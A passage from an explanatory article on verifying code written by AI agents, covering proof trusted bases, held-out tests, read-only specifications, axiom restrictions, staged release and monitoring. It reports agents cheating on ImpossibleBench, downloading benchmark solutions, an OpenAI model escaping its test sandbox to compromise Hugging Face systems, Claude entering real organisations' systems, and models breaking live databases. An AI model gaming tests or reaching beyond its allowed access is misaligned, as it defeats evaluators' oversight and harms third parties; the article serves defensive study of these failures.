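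Bespoke OLAP is a similar system that checks its generated code with tests instead of a proof. Both systems fitted their code to the benchmark and relied on assumptions about the data. With the proof, a broken assumption made the program slow. Bespoke OLAP's code could instead give wrong answers with no warning, because nothing forced it to check its assumptions. Lao and Trummer built valid databases that broke these assumptions and got wrong answers for 16 of the 28 query templates. One program could handle at most 64 items per order, so an order with 70 items gave a wrong result. Some of the databases were far-fetched, but one failure needed only the original data and a currency that the agents had not seen during development, for which the program returned 21 of 22 rows.

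### What a proof takes on trust

Every proof depends on a trusted base, the tools and assumptions that must be correct for the proof to hold. For GenDB-V, Lao and Trummer list their definition of SQL, the program that turns queries into theorems, the verifier Verus and its solver, the Rust compiler, the operating system and the hardware. The proof that every query finishes also assumes enough memory. The list includes no agent-written code, because Verus checks all of it.

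Proofs do remove bugs from the code they cover. Lao and Trummer cite results from Csmith, a program that generates random tests for compilers. Csmith led to reports of 79 bugs in GCC and 202 in LLVM. In about six years of processor time, it found no case where the verified parts of CompCert, a compiler with a machine-checked proof, produced wrong code. Most known bugs in verified systems are in the trusted base or in code that no theorem covers.

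The specification is one such place. While building Vero, the benchmark of whole Lean projects, Ye and colleagues let agents submit proofs that no program could satisfy a given specification, or that the benchmark's own reference code violated one. These proofs exposed several errors that manual review had missed, and the counterexamples helped correct them. An impossible specification can be noticed because every attempt to satisfy it fails, but one that is too weak produces no such failures, as the vacuous specifications in the previous section showed.

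The tools and the surrounding code can also have bugs. Two bugs were found in the compression library lean-zip, one in Lean's runtime and the other in an archive reader that no theorem covered, so neither contradicted any theorem about the library.

Assumptions about the environment are the least visible part of what a proof depends on. A proof that a storage system survives power failures may assume that the disk has saved the data once it reports a save. If the disk reports too early and the power then fails, data can be lost even though the theorem is still true.

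A small trusted base is still much easier to check than a large program. Lao and Trummer kept the translation from SQL simple by giving their definition one element for each element of a parsed query, so a person can compare them one by one. But an error there would affect every engine they produce. They took their definition from the PostgreSQL documentation and list further validation of it as future work. The proved code gave the same answers as DuckDB on all the databases they tested, which is some evidence that the definition is right.

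### How often agents satisfy the tests without doing the task

A passing test usually doesn't show whether the agent did the task or found a way around it. *ImpossibleBench* (2025) solves this by altering coding tasks so that no honest solution can pass, which makes the pass rate a measure of how often a model cheats. The leading models of the time frequently cheated on these tasks, and stronger models generally cheated more.

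These results suggest that switching to a stronger model will not remove the problem. Agents may cheat less often in ordinary work, where an honest solution normally exists and is often easier to find. The models tested are more than a year old, and their cheating rates may not apply to current ones.

Evidence from ordinary benchmark runs is less systematic. According to Foma, the operators of one leaderboard for agent software found 322 trials in which an agent had downloaded the published solution or the tests. They described this count as a minimum, and it cannot be converted to a rate without the total number of trials. The benchmark's rules had not forbidden such downloads. The operators added a rule against them and repeated the affected tasks without internet access.

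In the most serious case, in July 2026, an OpenAI model taking a cybersecurity test broke out of its isolated environment, reached the internet and compromised systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. It was looking for the test's reference solutions. Anthropic then reviewed 141,006 of its own evaluation runs and found three in which Claude had entered real organisations' systems through a misconfigured test environment. The Claude models had been told that there was no internet access and treated the real systems as part of the exercise; they had not gone looking for answers. Krentsel and colleagues class both incidents as reward hacking that exploited an environment gap, because the evaluators had wrongly assumed that the environments were isolated. Anthropic considered its own case closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the model's alignment. Both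 views lead to much the same precaution of testing the isolation before a run.

### Safeguards around the verifier

Held-out tests have the best evidence behind them. For GenDB-V, they revealed that a quarter of the runs were very slow, although the visible benchmark had shown no slow runs. In Vempaty and colleagues' audit, 11% to 15% of the fully verified programs failed them. Held-out tests work only while the agent learns nothing from them. If a team sends each failure back for repair, they gradually become ordinary development tests, and the team needs new ones for the final check.

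A clean result on held-out tests can also be weaker evidence than it looks. The revised GenDB-V code had no very slow runs in 5,060, but those runs shared 29 databases, and a weakness would probably affect many runs on the same database. If each database counts as one independent trial, the result is compatible with a failure rate of up to 10%, because code that fails on 10% of databases would still pass all 29 about 5% of the time (0.9^29). The 29 were also not a random sample of customers' databases.

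Protected files stop an agent from changing what it has to prove. In GenDB-V, every specification file and the function that users call are read-only. That function passes the agent's code only the inputs allowed by the theorem and requires the proved result in return. The agent therefore can't add a convenient precondition or prove a theorem about a function that the finished program never uses.

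Grading in a fresh copy, as Vero does, has a similar effect. Any change outside the permitted regions disappears before the check, so this method doesn't depend on getting every file permission right.

Proofs need a further restriction because proof languages let users assume statements without proving them. An agent that could assume a false statement could prove anything. Ye and colleagues therefore reject any proof that depends on an axiom (an assumed statement) outside an approved list. Lao and Trummer disable the commands that skip a proof step and reject Rust features that Verus can't reason about. Metadata's *TLAPS-Bench* (2026) describes similar guards in a benchmark of 265 TLA+ proofs about real systems and protocols.

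Read-only files, fresh copies and axiom lists each block one kind of trick completely if they work and have no effect on the others, so they don't have detection rates as a reviewer does. Detecting subtler tricks takes judgment. For example, an agent might write a proof about code that differs from the code that runs. Ye and colleagues use fixed rules and a language model to look for such cases, and either could miss one.

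In *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, Ganhotra (2026) proposes that every leaderboard be published with an audit trail. This would include checks for leaked answers and a list of hidden requirements in the tests. Such requirements have been a recurring flaw in coding benchmarks.

Having one agent propose a change and another approve it also helped in a test by PostgresAI, a company that sells such a system. Its *PGAIBench and AAA* (2026) reports that leading models acting alone broke live databases 13 times. In the company's design, one model drafts a change and rehearses it on copies of the database, and a second reviews the request together with measurements from the rehearsal. Only a conventional program with fixed behaviour can then change the real database. This arrangement blocked 12 of the 13 harmful changes and approved 99.7% of the safe ones.

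### Staged release and monitoring

Since the remaining gaps lie outside the coding loop, Krentsel and colleagues add an outer loop in which people use evidence from the running code to revise the requirements, the assumed environment or the verifier. Most parts of this outer loop are established practice in running large services. Krentsel and colleagues argue that these precautions are no longer optional, because teams should treat code from agents as possibly compromised until independent evidence shows otherwise.

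A release can go through four stages, each of which starts only if the previous one went well:

1. Run the program on recorded or simulated traffic.
2. Send it a copy of live traffic, but don't use its answers.
3. Let a small group of users depend on it.
4. Extend it to everyone gradually, with a tested way to go back.

Real clients' values do not come from the benchmark's seed, so the second stage would have caught the key-value store if someone had compared its answers with the old version's.

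Testing a new version on a small share of traffic reveals rare faults slowly. Suppose a fault affects one request in 10,000 and a service handles a million requests a day. If the new version gets 1% of the traffic, it receives 10,000 requests on the first day, and the chance that at least one triggers the fault is 1 − 0.9999^10,000, or about 63%. After three days the chance is 95%. Faults that appear only at the end of a month or during a large outage would still go undetected.

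These figures also depend on someone noticing the failure. A wrong value doesn't crash anything, so the team needs a monitor, a program that checks requirements and assumptions while the software runs. For the key-value store, Krentsel and colleagues suggest comparing returned values with those that clients wrote. Monitoring assumptions can give a warning before users see any harm. GenDB-V's code, for example, already checks whether each row is in its expected place. A monitor that counted the misses would show that the data no longer matched the assumption, and the system could then pass the queries to a conventional engine, as Lao suggested in reply to Neumann. An agent can write such monitors, but a monitor based on the same incomplete requirements as the code will miss the same problems. Krentsel and colleagues therefore want people to review the monitors and add independent measurements.

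After a failure, the team first saves enough evidence to reproduce it, then decides what was wrong:

| What the team finds | What it changes |
|---|---|
| The program broke a recorded requirement under conditions that the verifier should have covered | The program, plus a new regression test |
| The requirements allowed behaviour that people reject | The requirements, plus a check for the new one |
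| Real conditions differed from the assumed ones | The assumed environment, and the verifier, monitors or limits on use as needed |

The agent then works through the coding loop again, and the release restarts with a small group. If only the program were fixed, the next version could pass its checks with the same fault. The key-value store needs both of the last two repairs: a written requirement to keep whatever clients supply, and test values that a program can't predict.

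Agents can do much of this work, such as sorting through logs, reproducing failures and proposing new requirements. The people responsible for the software still have to decide which behaviour is acceptable, and Krentsel and colleagues expect human attention to become the scarcest resource. They suggest saving it for cases that past decisions don't cover, like the first four-figure refund, and limiting agents to reversible actions when nobody is available to answer. A known drawback is that people who step in only for rare, difficult cases get little practice at handling them and may come to approve whatever the system recommends.

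The revisions can become outdated. If a team doubles a time limit because another service is slow, the team should restore the old limit once that service is fixed. The longer limit would also be harmful in a program that has to respond quickly. Krentsel and colleagues therefore propose recording each lesson's evidence, scope and owner, along with the conditions for reviewing it. Keeping a large collection of such rules consistent is an open problem, and earlier expert systems, which stored human knowledge as explicit rules, had the same problem. The outer loop as a whole is also a proposal. Its parts have a long record in human-run services, but Krentsel and colleagues do not measure how many failures it would prevent when agents write the code.
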